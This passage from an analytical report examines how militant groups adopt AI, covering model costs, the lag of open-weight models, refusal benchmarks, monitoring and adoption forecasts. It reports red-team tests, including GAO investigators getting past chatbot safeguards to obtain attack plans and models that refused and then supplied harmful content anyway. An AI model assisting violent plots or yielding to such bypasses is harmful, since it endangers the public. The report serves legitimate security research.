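CSIS accepts part of the objection. Byman and Subrahmanian write that AI may help smaller actors do things that once required larger organisations, but that it does not replace trust, financing or real-world experience. Both can be true if we separate work done on a computer from work people do in the world. The objection is strong for fraud, propaganda or hacking, where nearly all the work is done on a computer. It is weaker for a bombing, because someone must still buy the materials, build the device and carry it to the target. In suicide bombing, the hardest organisational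 task was persuading people to die. We don't know whether a chatbot could do that reliably, but the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge are a reason not to assume that it couldn't.

Neither Horowitz's sample nor RAND's covers lone attackers or cells that form for a single attack, so the older research is least helpful about the people who would gain most. The best evidence for the objection would be one or two people using AI to do something that had previously taken a team. None of the European and North American plots known since the start of 2025 clearly fits that description, and the lone bombers among them did only what lone bombers had done before.

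## Computing power, cost and access as limits on adoption

A group can use AI agents in place of missing staff only if it can obtain the agents and pay to use them. How hard that is depends on whether the group wants to train a model, adapt one or run one. Training means building a model from scratch with vast amounts of data. Adapting means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. Running a model means giving it a question or a task and getting a result. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, while anyone with a phone can use one, a difference that is lost when people lump all three together, as they often do, as "access to AI".

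### Training, adapting and running

Training a frontier model is far beyond the means of any militant group. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, though it labels the figure speculative. A gaming graphics card running continuously at 200 trillion operations a second would need about 10,000 years to do that many. AI companies use huge numbers of specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which presumably covers serving customers as well as training.

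The cost of developing an AI model matters little for most misuse, because groups can use existing models. Islamic State did not have to design the quadcopters it used to bomb Mosul, and CSIS expects terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial AI models and open-source tools.

Adapting an open-weight model is cheap. CTC Sentinel, a journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports that researchers have adapted a model with 70 billion parameters on a single graphics card for less than $200. CSIS thinks even a mediocre software developer could produce an "extremist chatbot" from available models. Adaptation can also weaken a model's safeguards, though this sometimes makes the model worse at other tasks. People share altered models online, so one person's work can serve many users.

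Running a model is cheaper still, and several hosted chatbots have free versions. Running a model at home requires suitable hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The largest open-weight models need far more powerful hardware. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and will not run on hardware that an individual is likely to own.

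The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had AI models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In each attempt, a model could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives prices for these attempts, and the table shows how many a group could buy with $3,000.

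| Choice | Price | What $3,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Far beyond the budget | Nothing useful |
| Adapt a 70-billion-parameter model | Under $200 each time | At least 15 adaptations |
| Buy a top gaming card | Under $2,500 (August 2025) | One card, and part of a computer to put it in |
| Rent Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model of February 2026 | About $85 per attempt | 35 attempts |
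| Rent GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of June 2026 | About $46 per attempt | 65 attempts |
| Rent DeepSeek V4-Pro, a cheaper open-weight model | $1.19 per attempt | About 2,500 attempts |

GLM-5.2 got about as far through the network as a frontier model from November 2025, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a lesser closed model released seven months before it. Renting still gives the group a better model than the gaming card would, but the card offers privacy because no company sees the group's questions.

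Cost hardly limits access to simple advice, because an ordinary answer costs a few cents at most. An organised group can also afford long AI tasks; Islamic State, for example, was spending thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment in Mosul. A teenager may not have $3,000 for a long task, but he can still get simple advice from a free chatbot.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that continued, work that costs $3,000 today would cost $300 to $600 in a year and $30 to $120 in two.

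### How far behind downloadable models are

Someone who wants to avoid AI companies' safeguards and monitoring has to use open-weight models, which lag behind the best closed ones. Researchers measure this lag by how long ago the best closed models performed as well as today's best open-weight models.

| Estimate | What it measured | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
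| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The newest of these figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, whose estimate of a four-month lag is probably too low. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI's researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in as few as 5 per cent of their statistical resamples. When they required it to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

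A rough cross-check gives a similar lag. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Two facts suggest that the true lag is longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation that put DeepSeek V4-Pro eight months behind the frontier.

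It is unclear whether the lag between open-weight models and the frontier is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four, while AISI's cyber estimate fell to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability if the frontier has just jumped, as it did in cyber in April 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model in cyber at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CTC Sentinel reports that in a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5.

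Capabilities take longer to reach home computers. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of a 6 to 12 month delay may be too short in practice, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that a model running on a single gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Since GLM-5.2 matched closed models from between November 2025 and February 2026, the full delay would be about two years. This is one person's forecast, but Osman's company works on local AI, which gives him a reason to forecast too short a delay rather than too long a one. For a large model's full range of abilities, two years may be a better estimate than one.

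### Why the frontier stays ahead

If models keep getting cheaper, the leading companies might be expected to lose their advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this need not happen. They write a model's performance *p* as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money a developer spends on computing for training, *f*ₕ gives the number of operations that the money buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance that those operations produce. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ.

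Such improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year. Companies with very large budgets benefit from the same improvements, so they stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first. Leading companies have also increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap.

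Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year. In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, close to GPT-5's 150, apparently with less than a tenth as much training computation. But by the end of February the best closed model had reached almost 157.

Pilz and colleagues infer that dangerous capabilities will appear first in the models of a few large developers and spread later, which gives governments and companies some time to prepare. However, their equation describes the cost of training, and once a developer publishes a model's parameters, everyone else can use the model without paying that cost. They note that such a release is irreversible. Militants will not train models anyway, so the delay for them depends mostly on when a capable developer decides to publish a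 model's parameters.

How much protection defenders get from having newer models depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling, and many of the tasks militants give models have a fairly low ceiling. A model that can translate a sermon or explain how to maintain a captured rifle remains just as useful when a better model appears. In hacking, by contrast, defenders with the newest models may find and fix a flaw before attackers with older models can exploit it. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model.

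### Scarce memory and chip rules

Events in 2026 could slow the spread of capability somewhat. AI data centres have bought so much memory that other buyers face shortages. The $2,500 price for a gaming card dates from before the worst of the shortages, so running a model at home probably costs more now. Rental prices may also fall more slowly than before, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply.

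Chip rules could matter more, because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. If the restrictions delay those companies' releases, everyone who depends on downloadable models, including militants, will wait longer for new capabilities. The restrictions don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

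### What models answer in tests

Hosted models are affordable, so the main obstacle to misusing them is that they may refuse to help. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) announced the first AI benchmark built specifically around terrorist misuse. The researchers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Four of the models were closed and 23 were open-weight, including two whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the prompts covered 26 of the about 150 kinds of misuse that the organisation had identified.

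The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses they began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway. Graders judged that about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond an ordinary web search. Leaving out the two altered models, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, would raise the full refusal rate only to about 61 per cent, assuming every model answered the same number of prompts.

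The models refused around 80 per cent of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about knives or acquiring firearms. They complied with 17 to 42 per cent of requests with the same technical content, depending on the purpose the user stated. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight one, ranked safest, so unmodified open-weight models were not uniformly less safe than closed ones.

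The benchmark's best feature is its comparison with web search. The researchers had an AI agent run equivalent searches to gather what a competent person might find in a similar time, then graded the difference. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond this. Nine gave accurate operational detail. CTC Sentinel calls all the figures lower bounds because a persistent user would get more than a single question yields. That is fair for how much information the models will provide, but not for how much the answers would help, because nobody tried to act on them.

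The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested persistence directly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that its investigators ran in spring 2026, with results released on 18 November. They randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a home-made bomb or an attack on the electrical grid, and tested it once. All four platforms produced an attack plan with a target, location, timing and method in less than 12 hours.

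Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past these safeguards with techniques that were already common. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. GAO says the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

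According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI told GAO that they test their systems continually and use several layers of protection. All four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO gave its findings to the companies that asked and withheld details from the public. Nobody has published a repeat of the tests on the newer versions, so it is uncertain how much those improvements help.

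GAO's tests show that a determined and skilled user could get a plan from each of the four platforms. GAO ran only one trial per platform, so the tests cannot show how often this would happen or which company's safeguards are strongest. The tests also had no comparison group working from web searches, so the claim about saving weeks or months is a judgement.

Another test did find large differences between companies. For *Killer Apps*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots by posing as teenagers planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the two most compliant chatbots assisted in 97 and 100 per cent of responses, whereas Claude discouraged violence 76 per cent of the time.

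### From a harmful answer to a real attack

A harmful answer provides uplift only if it lets someone do more than they otherwise could. GAO's investigators could ask a bomb squad commander whether a plan was sound, but an attacker working alone may not notice an error until a device fails or kills him. In the Boston laboratory trial, people using leading models without safety filters finished the core tasks no more often than people with the internet alone. A bomb is simpler than a virus, so the benefit could be larger for bomb-making, but neither GAO nor Tech Against Terrorism measured it.

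Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will eventually find most information. He told DW that AI models change "speed, ease and comprehensiveness", and that a bomb-making coach is very different from a manual. Dass, interviewed for the same article, expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that AI will cause more attacks or make them succeed. Hadley's point about coaching is persuasive when applied to people who would have given up on a confusing manual. Dass is right that an attack also depends on materials, nerve and luck.

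Field records cannot yet settle this. Tech Against Terrorism has logged more than 30 cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which AI acted as an operational assistant, and these are linked to more than 70 deaths. Many of those victims might have died even if the attackers had not used AI. Failed attempts are also informative, though they get less attention. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to use its model to build missiles.

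### Bans, identity checks and monitoring

A company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious patterns across many conversations, even when each question looks innocent. It can then close the account and, in serious cases, tell the police. The Tumbler Ridge case showed the weakness of a ban by itself, because the attacker opened another account after OpenAI closed the first. DW reports that British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report the attacker's activity.

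Identity checks would make bans harder to escape. If opening an account required a verified document or payment card, a banned user could not simply sign up again with a new email address, and police would know whom to look for. Checks work less well when the account holder and the user are different people. Boko Haram's factions reportedly had contacts outside Nigeria who helped manage their paid subscriptions, and some extremists share accounts to save money. Checks also require law-abiding users to give up some privacy, which makes companies reluctant to impose them on a free product.

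None of these measures reliably covers open-weight models. CTC Sentinel argues that an altered open-weight model on private hardware is "close to an ideal terrorist technology", because it is cheap, adaptable and runs without an account that a provider could close. That description fits small models better than large ones, which still need expensive equipment and someone who can operate it.

A company that runs large open-weight models for paying customers removes this hardware problem, but it can monitor what those customers do. CTC Sentinel recommends placing safety obligations on these companies as well as on developers. It warns about a service in a permissive country offering a frontier-level model without safeguards, because anyone with an account could use a model too large to run at home.

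Most known plotters have used ordinary hosted chatbots, even though they could have downloaded a model. Convenience probably mattered more to them than secrecy, as it did for the jihadists who used WhatsApp while distrusting its owner. Stronger safeguards on the main platforms would push some plotters towards open-weight models. Switching would mean accepting a weaker model or more setup work, and some plotters would probably not bother.

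## How long adoption took, and what that implies for forecasts of AI misuse

Plotters who stick with ordinary hosted chatbots are behaving like earlier militants, who mostly used whatever was easiest to get. The time those militants took to adopt new technologies is therefore some guide to how soon others will use the next AI capability. Its reliability depends on the starting point used to measure adoption time and on whether the data include technologies that militants never mastered.

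### The lags

The figures in the table start from the year when ordinary customers could first get each technology. They are differences between calendar years, so any figure may be off by a year.

| Technology and starting year | Years to first use | Years to effective use | Years to routine use | Discovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite (1866) | 15 | Unclear | Unclear | Under 1 |
| Strong encryption (about 1995) | 12 | 20 | 21 | Under 1 |
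| Destructive cyberattack (home internet, about 1995) | Not yet after 31 | Not yet | Not yet | Unknown |
| Twitter (2006) | Not dated | 7 | 8 | Under 1 |
| Bitcoin (2009) | 7 | Not yet after 16 | Not yet after 16 | Under 1 |
| Camera drones (2013) | 1 | 4 (bombing) | 4 (bombing) | Up to 2 |
| 3D-printed guns (2013) | 6 | 11 | Not shown after 11 | Up to 3 |
| Facebook Live (2016) | 0 | 3 | Does not apply | Under 1 |
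| Chatbots (ChatGPT, 2022) | 1 | Unproved | About 2 | Up to 3 |

Several entries are judgement calls. Dynamite has no clear date of effective use: it killed a tsar, but the Fenians' bombs achieved little. 3D-printed guns count as effective only because of their use by rebels in Myanmar. The Bitcoin date comes from a fundraising appeal by a jihadist media outlet in Gaza. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues call this appeal the first known use of cryptocurrency by a terrorist organisation. The press reported it in August 2016, and it raised 0.929 bitcoin, then worth $540.

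Some weapons, such as the IRA's mortars and Aum's sarin, never had a consumer release, so they are missing from the table.

### What changes the medians

The next table leaves out chatbots because we want to forecast them. A median can include a technology that militants have not yet mastered, because we only need to know that its lag is longer than the median. The last two rows measure the lag for encryption from Telegram's release in 2013 and for printed guns from the FGC-9's release in 2020, when easier or better versions appeared.

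| Median lag in years | First use | Effective use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| From release, dated cases only | 6.5 (range 0–15) | 7 (range 3–20) | 8 (range 4–21) |
| From release, counting "not yet" | 7 | 11 | Over 13 |
| From an easier version, dated cases only | 1.5 (range 0–15) | 4 (range 2–7) | 4 (range 3–8) |
| From an easier version, counting "not yet" | 2 | 4 | Over 6 |

Militants took four years to use printed guns effectively if the count starts in 2020, and eleven if it starts in 2013. Both figures are true, so a writer can cite the first to show that militants are fast or the second to show that they are slow. The shorter figure is useful for an AI product that is already easy to use, but it relies on hindsight, because nobody knew in 2013 that the printed gun worth waiting for would arrive in 2020.

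Even the longer figure describes the fastest adopters, because each row records the first group anywhere to reach a milestone. Islamic State alone supplied three of the five dates for effective use. The typical group is much slower. By 2006, 23 years after Hezbollah's campaign made suicide bombing famous, only 41 of the 233 groups in Horowitz's tests had adopted it. Chávez and Swed found about 40 armed groups using drones by 2020, out of roughly a thousand. Fewer than half the groups had adopted the method in either case, so the median lag could not yet be calculated.

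A sample of nine hand-picked technologies cannot support a probability estimate, and adding or removing two cases would change most of the medians. The cases do show that militants adopt some technologies quickly and others slowly, and they suggest limits for a forecast. They also fit the view that communication tools spread faster than weapons, although drones and encryption are exceptions.

Violent groups appear to have adopted chatbots quickly compared with other technologies. Boko Haram's factions reportedly took about two years to make chatbot use routine, half as long as Islamic State took with drone bombing. The gap is smaller if we count Islamic State's scouting flights, which were routine by 2015.

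### Three years in the dark

Outsiders discovered most of these adoptions quickly because the use was public, as when a bomb went off or a group asked strangers for bitcoin. Discovery took longer when militants worked in private, as with Islamic State's plans to bomb from the air.

Some AI misuse becomes public quickly, and some takes years. Propaganda appeared in public within a year of ChatGPT's release. Plots in Western countries also surface fast, since an arrest makes news. An ICCT analysis published on 28 October 2026 already discussed a Montreal teenager arrested in late August. But former members date the first AI training in Boko Haram's camps to 2023, and Juelich's field evidence was not published until July 2026. The public record therefore overrepresents lone attackers in rich countries and has the least information about organised groups in war zones.

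This delay affects how much can be inferred from an absence of reports. If another group began using AI agents this year, comparable evidence might not appear until 2029. Epidemiologists use past reporting delays to adjust recent case counts for reports that have not arrived yet. Nobody can do that here, because one long delay is not enough to estimate a typical one. The absence of reports since about 2023 is therefore very weak evidence about private uses of AI, but it is still fairly good evidence about public ones, such as large attacks, which would be hard to miss.

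HSToday lists questions the interviews did not answer, including how far the practice has spread and which other groups have received training. Both matter for a forecast.

### Scoring the 2019 forecast

In November 2019 Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues predicted which AI systems violent non-state actors would adopt within five years. They asked whether a system would be cheap, easy to use and on sale, and whether it suited what such groups already did. They rated adoption "likely" for systems that passed both tests and possible for the rest. They stressed that groups likely to adopt a system would not necessarily use it successfully.

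| AI system | Rating in 2019 | What happened by November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Likely | Islamic State's network used AI newsreaders from March 2024 |
| Chatbots | Likely | Supporters used them from 2023, mainly as a source of help |
| Software that maps social networks | Possible | No well-documented case |
| Voice AI and automated deception | Possible, though the text calls it unlikely | Synthetic voices in propaganda; no well-documented automated scam by militants |
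| Recognition of people and objects | Possible | No well-documented case |

The forecast was more accurate about which tools militants would adopt than about how they would use them. Militants adopted both of the tools it rated likely, but mostly not those it rated possible. For deepfakes, Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues imagined fabricated footage of Western soldiers desecrating the Qur'an, or of George W. Bush plotting the September 2001 attacks. Islamic State's supporters instead used the technology to create a newsreader. For chatbots, they imagined programs that would post inflammatory messages or approach recruits, but did not mention a fighter asking one for advice. Recruiting chatbots still seem to be mainly a future concern. GNET quotes Jonathan Hall, the British reviewer of terrorism laws, warning that they "could provide a new radicalisation dynamic".

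Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues wrongly predicted that voice AI would stay out of militants' reach because even Google was at an early stage with it. A former Boko Haram member quoted by ADF Magazine said of the group's chatbots, "You type in the question or use your voice". The group didn't need to develop the technology, because companies had put voice into a consumer product.

The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on what counts as adoption. A Brier score averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores zero and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. If "likely" meant 70 per cent and "possible" 30 per cent, the forecast scores a respectable 0.17 when deepfakes, chatbots and voice count as adopted. It scores exactly 0.25 if a stricter judge counts only the uses described in 2019 and accepts none of them as well documented.

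A forecast's score also depends on when it is judged. When the forecast window closed, nobody outside Boko Haram and its helpers had reported the AI units, so a judge in 2024 would have classed chatbot use as scattered experimentation.

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues also correctly predicted that the obstacles to using cryptocurrency would not entirely disappear within five years. This was easier to predict because it meant little would change.

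### Scoring the 2018 scenarios

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, a period that ended in February 2023. They listed 19 kinds of misuse across digital, physical and political security. They said these were not definitive forecasts, so it would be unfair to count each one that didn't happen as an error, but we can still ask whether they focused on the right kinds of misuse.

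Their digital scenarios, such as personalised scams and automated hacking, look accurate, but mostly for the organised criminals whom Wells contrasts with militants. Much of this crime became possible with chatbots that appeared at the very end of the five years or later.

The physical scenarios have fared worse as forecasts about militants. Militants have used commercial drones to deliver explosives, but Islamic State was already doing that before 2018, with human pilots. Brundage and colleagues also described swarms of machines that coordinate among themselves. Kempkey and colleagues report that Ukrainian units were using software of this kind by 2025, the first known routine use in combat, but have not yet seen AI abilities pass from such battlefields to non-state groups. The FLA's attack on Gao was not a swarm in this sense, since it reportedly took 18 pilots. CREST likewise describes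 terrorist drone swarms and autonomous vehicles as subjects of wide speculation.

Other old predictions are impossible to score. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey in which 62 per cent of people at a security conference expected attackers to use AI within twelve months, but they also explain that victims may be unable to tell whether a phishing campaign used AI, human labour or simple automation. For *Algorithms and Terrorism*, a 2021 United Nations report by UNICRI and UNCCT, 27 experts judged how likely terrorists were to use AI maliciously. Kempkey and colleagues report that 44 per cent thought it very likely and 56 per cent somewhat likely. The experts were right, but their prediction isn't much help because a single propaganda image made with AI would fulfil it.

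### A forecast with numbers

The best-scored forecast so far concerns the Boston laboratory trial, in which AI did not significantly improve novices' chances of finishing three core tasks. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

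| Share of novices expected to finish the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups expected AI to help more than it did. The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though 17 people are too few to establish that.

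Forecasters overestimated what a novice could do with AI at a laboratory bench in this trial, but that doesn't show that experts exaggerate AI in general. Parry and colleagues also note that AI has beaten most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks. A forecast of misuse has to be right about both how well AI performs on tests and what novices can do with it in practice.

### A worked forecast for AI agents

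One example is an AI agent that can finish, unaided, a software task that would take a skilled programmer a working week. Adoption time here starts when a hosted frontier model first does this, whenever that happens. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of tasks that agents can complete, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that forecasts METR's measure.

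The first step is waiting for the capability to become cheap and widely available. Large open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by as little as three or four months, while models that run on a home computer may trail it by about two years. Prices fall over a similar period. If prices dropped by a factor of five to ten each year, a task that cost $1,000 at first would cost $100 after 12 to 17 months.

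The next estimate is the wait before first use. Militants took up to two years to start using live video, drones, Telegram and the FGC-9. They took seven years to start using Bitcoin, but people who already use chatbots don't have to learn about an unfamiliar kind of product, so zero to two years seems reasonable for AI.

Violent non-state actors took about three years to go from first using drones and live video to using them effectively, and about five years with printed guns. Software can be tested faster and more quietly than a gun, so one year is a plausible minimum for AI.

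| Step | Range in years |
|---|---|
| Frontier release to cheap, wide availability | 0.3 to 2 |
| Availability to first use | 0 to 2 |
| First use to effective use | 1 to 5 |
| Whole process | 1.3 to 9 |

The midpoint of the total range is about five years. The extremes are unlikely because they would require every step to be fast or every step to be slow. If the steps were independent and every value within each range were equally likely, about 80 per cent of outcomes would fall between 3.3 and 7 years. That range is too narrow because the steps are not independent, since the same things that make a product easy to try also make it easy to use well. A true 80 per cent range would probably be wider than that but narrower than the full range.

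If a frontier model passed the test on 1 January 2027, first use would come between spring 2027 and the end of 2030, and effective use would most likely come around early 2032. Reliable public evidence could take another three years to appear.

This still assumes that effective use happens at all. Of the seven older technologies with a usable entry for effective use, militants have yet to master two, Bitcoin and destructive hacking. If we gave a quarter of the probability to "never, or not for decades", the chance of effective use by early 2032 would be about 37 per cent rather than 50. Hacking is especially relevant because an agent that writes software would seem most useful there. Terrorists could have hired or trained hackers for thirty years, and they may prefer attacks people can see. Agents might help them sooner with propaganda, which these groups already care a lot about. Wells cites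 a warning from Tech Against Terrorism that agents could run large numbers of extremist accounts.

A group willing to use a hosted model can skip the first step. If safeguards fail, first use could come within days of release. Skipping that step shortens the total by at most two years, because the group still has to learn what to do with the agent.

### Why timing is not harm

A technology can spread quickly and kill few people. Kempkey and colleagues, who study catastrophic terrorism, separate the questions with a simple model:

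expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity.

The attempt rate is how often people try, the success rate is the share of attempts that work, and severity is the average harm when one works. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues list 24 plots involving Islamic State's virtual planners, three of which killed a total of seven people. Multiplying the three factors gives 24 × 1/8 × 7/3 = 7 deaths. If a chatbot had doubled only the success rate, the total would have been 14. The Orlando shooting killed 49 people without a virtual planner. Rare, severe attacks can therefore matter more than a large increase in the typical plot's chance of success.

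The three factors also affect one another. Because of AI, a novice who would have used a knife might try a bomb instead. Severity could then rise while the success rate fell, and total harm might increase or decrease.

Kempkey and colleagues judge how likely each factor is to increase, now and as AI advances. They use a British government scale on which "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent and "a realistic possibility" 40 to 50 per cent.

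| Route | Attempt rate: now, later | Success rate: now, later | Severity: now, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills brought from war zones | Unlikely, unlikely | Likely, highly likely | Unlikely, realistic possibility |
| AI-assisted planning | Realistic possibility, likely | Realistic possibility, likely | Unlikely, realistic possibility |
| AI-enabled coordination between groups | Unlikely, realistic possibility | Unlikely, realistic possibility | Unlikely, realistic possibility |

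These ratings cover only the direction of change, so "highly likely" means that a rise of any size is highly likely. They also assume that militants get sufficiently capable AI, but Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when this will happen. Their model and the worked forecast therefore complement each other.

The middle row assumes that AI can adapt as a mentor does, without the risk that the mentor is an informant. But Kempkey and colleagues point out that bomb-making manuals were freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. Agents can already run some chemistry experiments in automated laboratories, but they can't carry a device past a guard. The coordination row has the least evidence, and Kempkey and colleagues are least confident in it.

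Where AI spreads also matters. Kempkey and colleagues cite the Global Terrorism Index figure that about 98 per cent of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict. A small improvement in ISWAP's attacks could therefore lead to more deaths than a large improvement in attacks by lone attackers in Europe, yet researchers know far more about the lone attackers.

Three factors may be too coarse for biological weapons. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses six parameters to divide an attack into stages. A forecaster can then ask, for example, what an AI "ops coach" that helped attackers avoid detection would change. A single success rate would not show that Aum failed at several stages.

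### What experts expect

Recent surveys estimate AI risks, though none gives the probability of a terrorist attack that AI made possible. The broadest is Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, conducted in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among members of the public.

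If such an event ever occurs, both the experts and the superforecasters see a one in four chance that it happens by 2031 and a one in two chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 16 per cent by 2031 and 31 per cent by 2035. Respondents most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon by people ranked lower, alongside transport accidents, so these figures are not forecasts about militants.

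Forecasts for biology give much smaller probabilities because they concern a much larger event. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a leading team of virologists at troubleshooting. Even these low probabilities imply 300 expected deaths a year without those capabilities and 1,500 with them, assuming a toll of 100,000.

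Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters a similar question for 2028, and the median was again 0.3 per cent. But the middle half of the answers varied two-hundredfold, from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent. "Human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents. Of the 65 forecasters who returned after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent. This modest change was probably reasonable, even though the result surprised most of them, because the trial tested novices with models from mid-2025.

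Other headline figures are easy to misread. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 25 experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons expect AI to increase the risk of bioweapon development meaningfully within three years, while only 12 per cent thought it was unlikely ever to do so. The 70 per cent is a share of experts, not the probability of an attack, and each respondent decided what "meaningfully" meant. According to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, so respondents answered before Juelich's findings were widely known.

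### Does AI break the pattern?

CSIS expects AI to fit the historical pattern and to bring modest gains. The speed of first use is consistent with this view, because fast experiments with a product like a free chatbot would fit the same pattern. A free chatbot has most of the traits on Cronin's list. It can also help someone fly a drone, and Broekaert and Clarke note that the technologies extremists adopt tend to reinforce one another.

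The case for a break from the historical pattern depends on what happens after first use. With every earlier technology, militants had to do the learning themselves or find a teacher. An AI agent could do some of the learning for them, and a newer model might fix last year's failures without any effort by the group. This would shorten the last step in the worked forecast, which accounts for most of the disagreement between the two views. If that step took between zero and one year instead of one to five, the middle of the whole range would fall from about five years to a little under three.

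So far the evidence weakly favours the older pattern. The known Western plots involve familiar methods, the laboratory trial found no clear gain on its main measure, and nobody has measured how much AI helped Boko Haram. The best evidence against the pattern is the factions' quick move to routine use, but they had foreign trainers. Nearly all of this evidence concerns models from 2023 to 2025, and most of it would look the same if the pattern had begun to break this year.

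Some observations would separate the two views better than another count of plots involving chatbots.

| Indicator | Expected if AI fits the pattern | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first to effective use of a new weapon | Several years, or a teacher | Under a year with no outside teacher |
| People needed for a complex attack | The same as before | One or two people do what used to take a team |
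| Repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models | Success with AI rises slowly | AI users succeed several times as often as the internet-only group |
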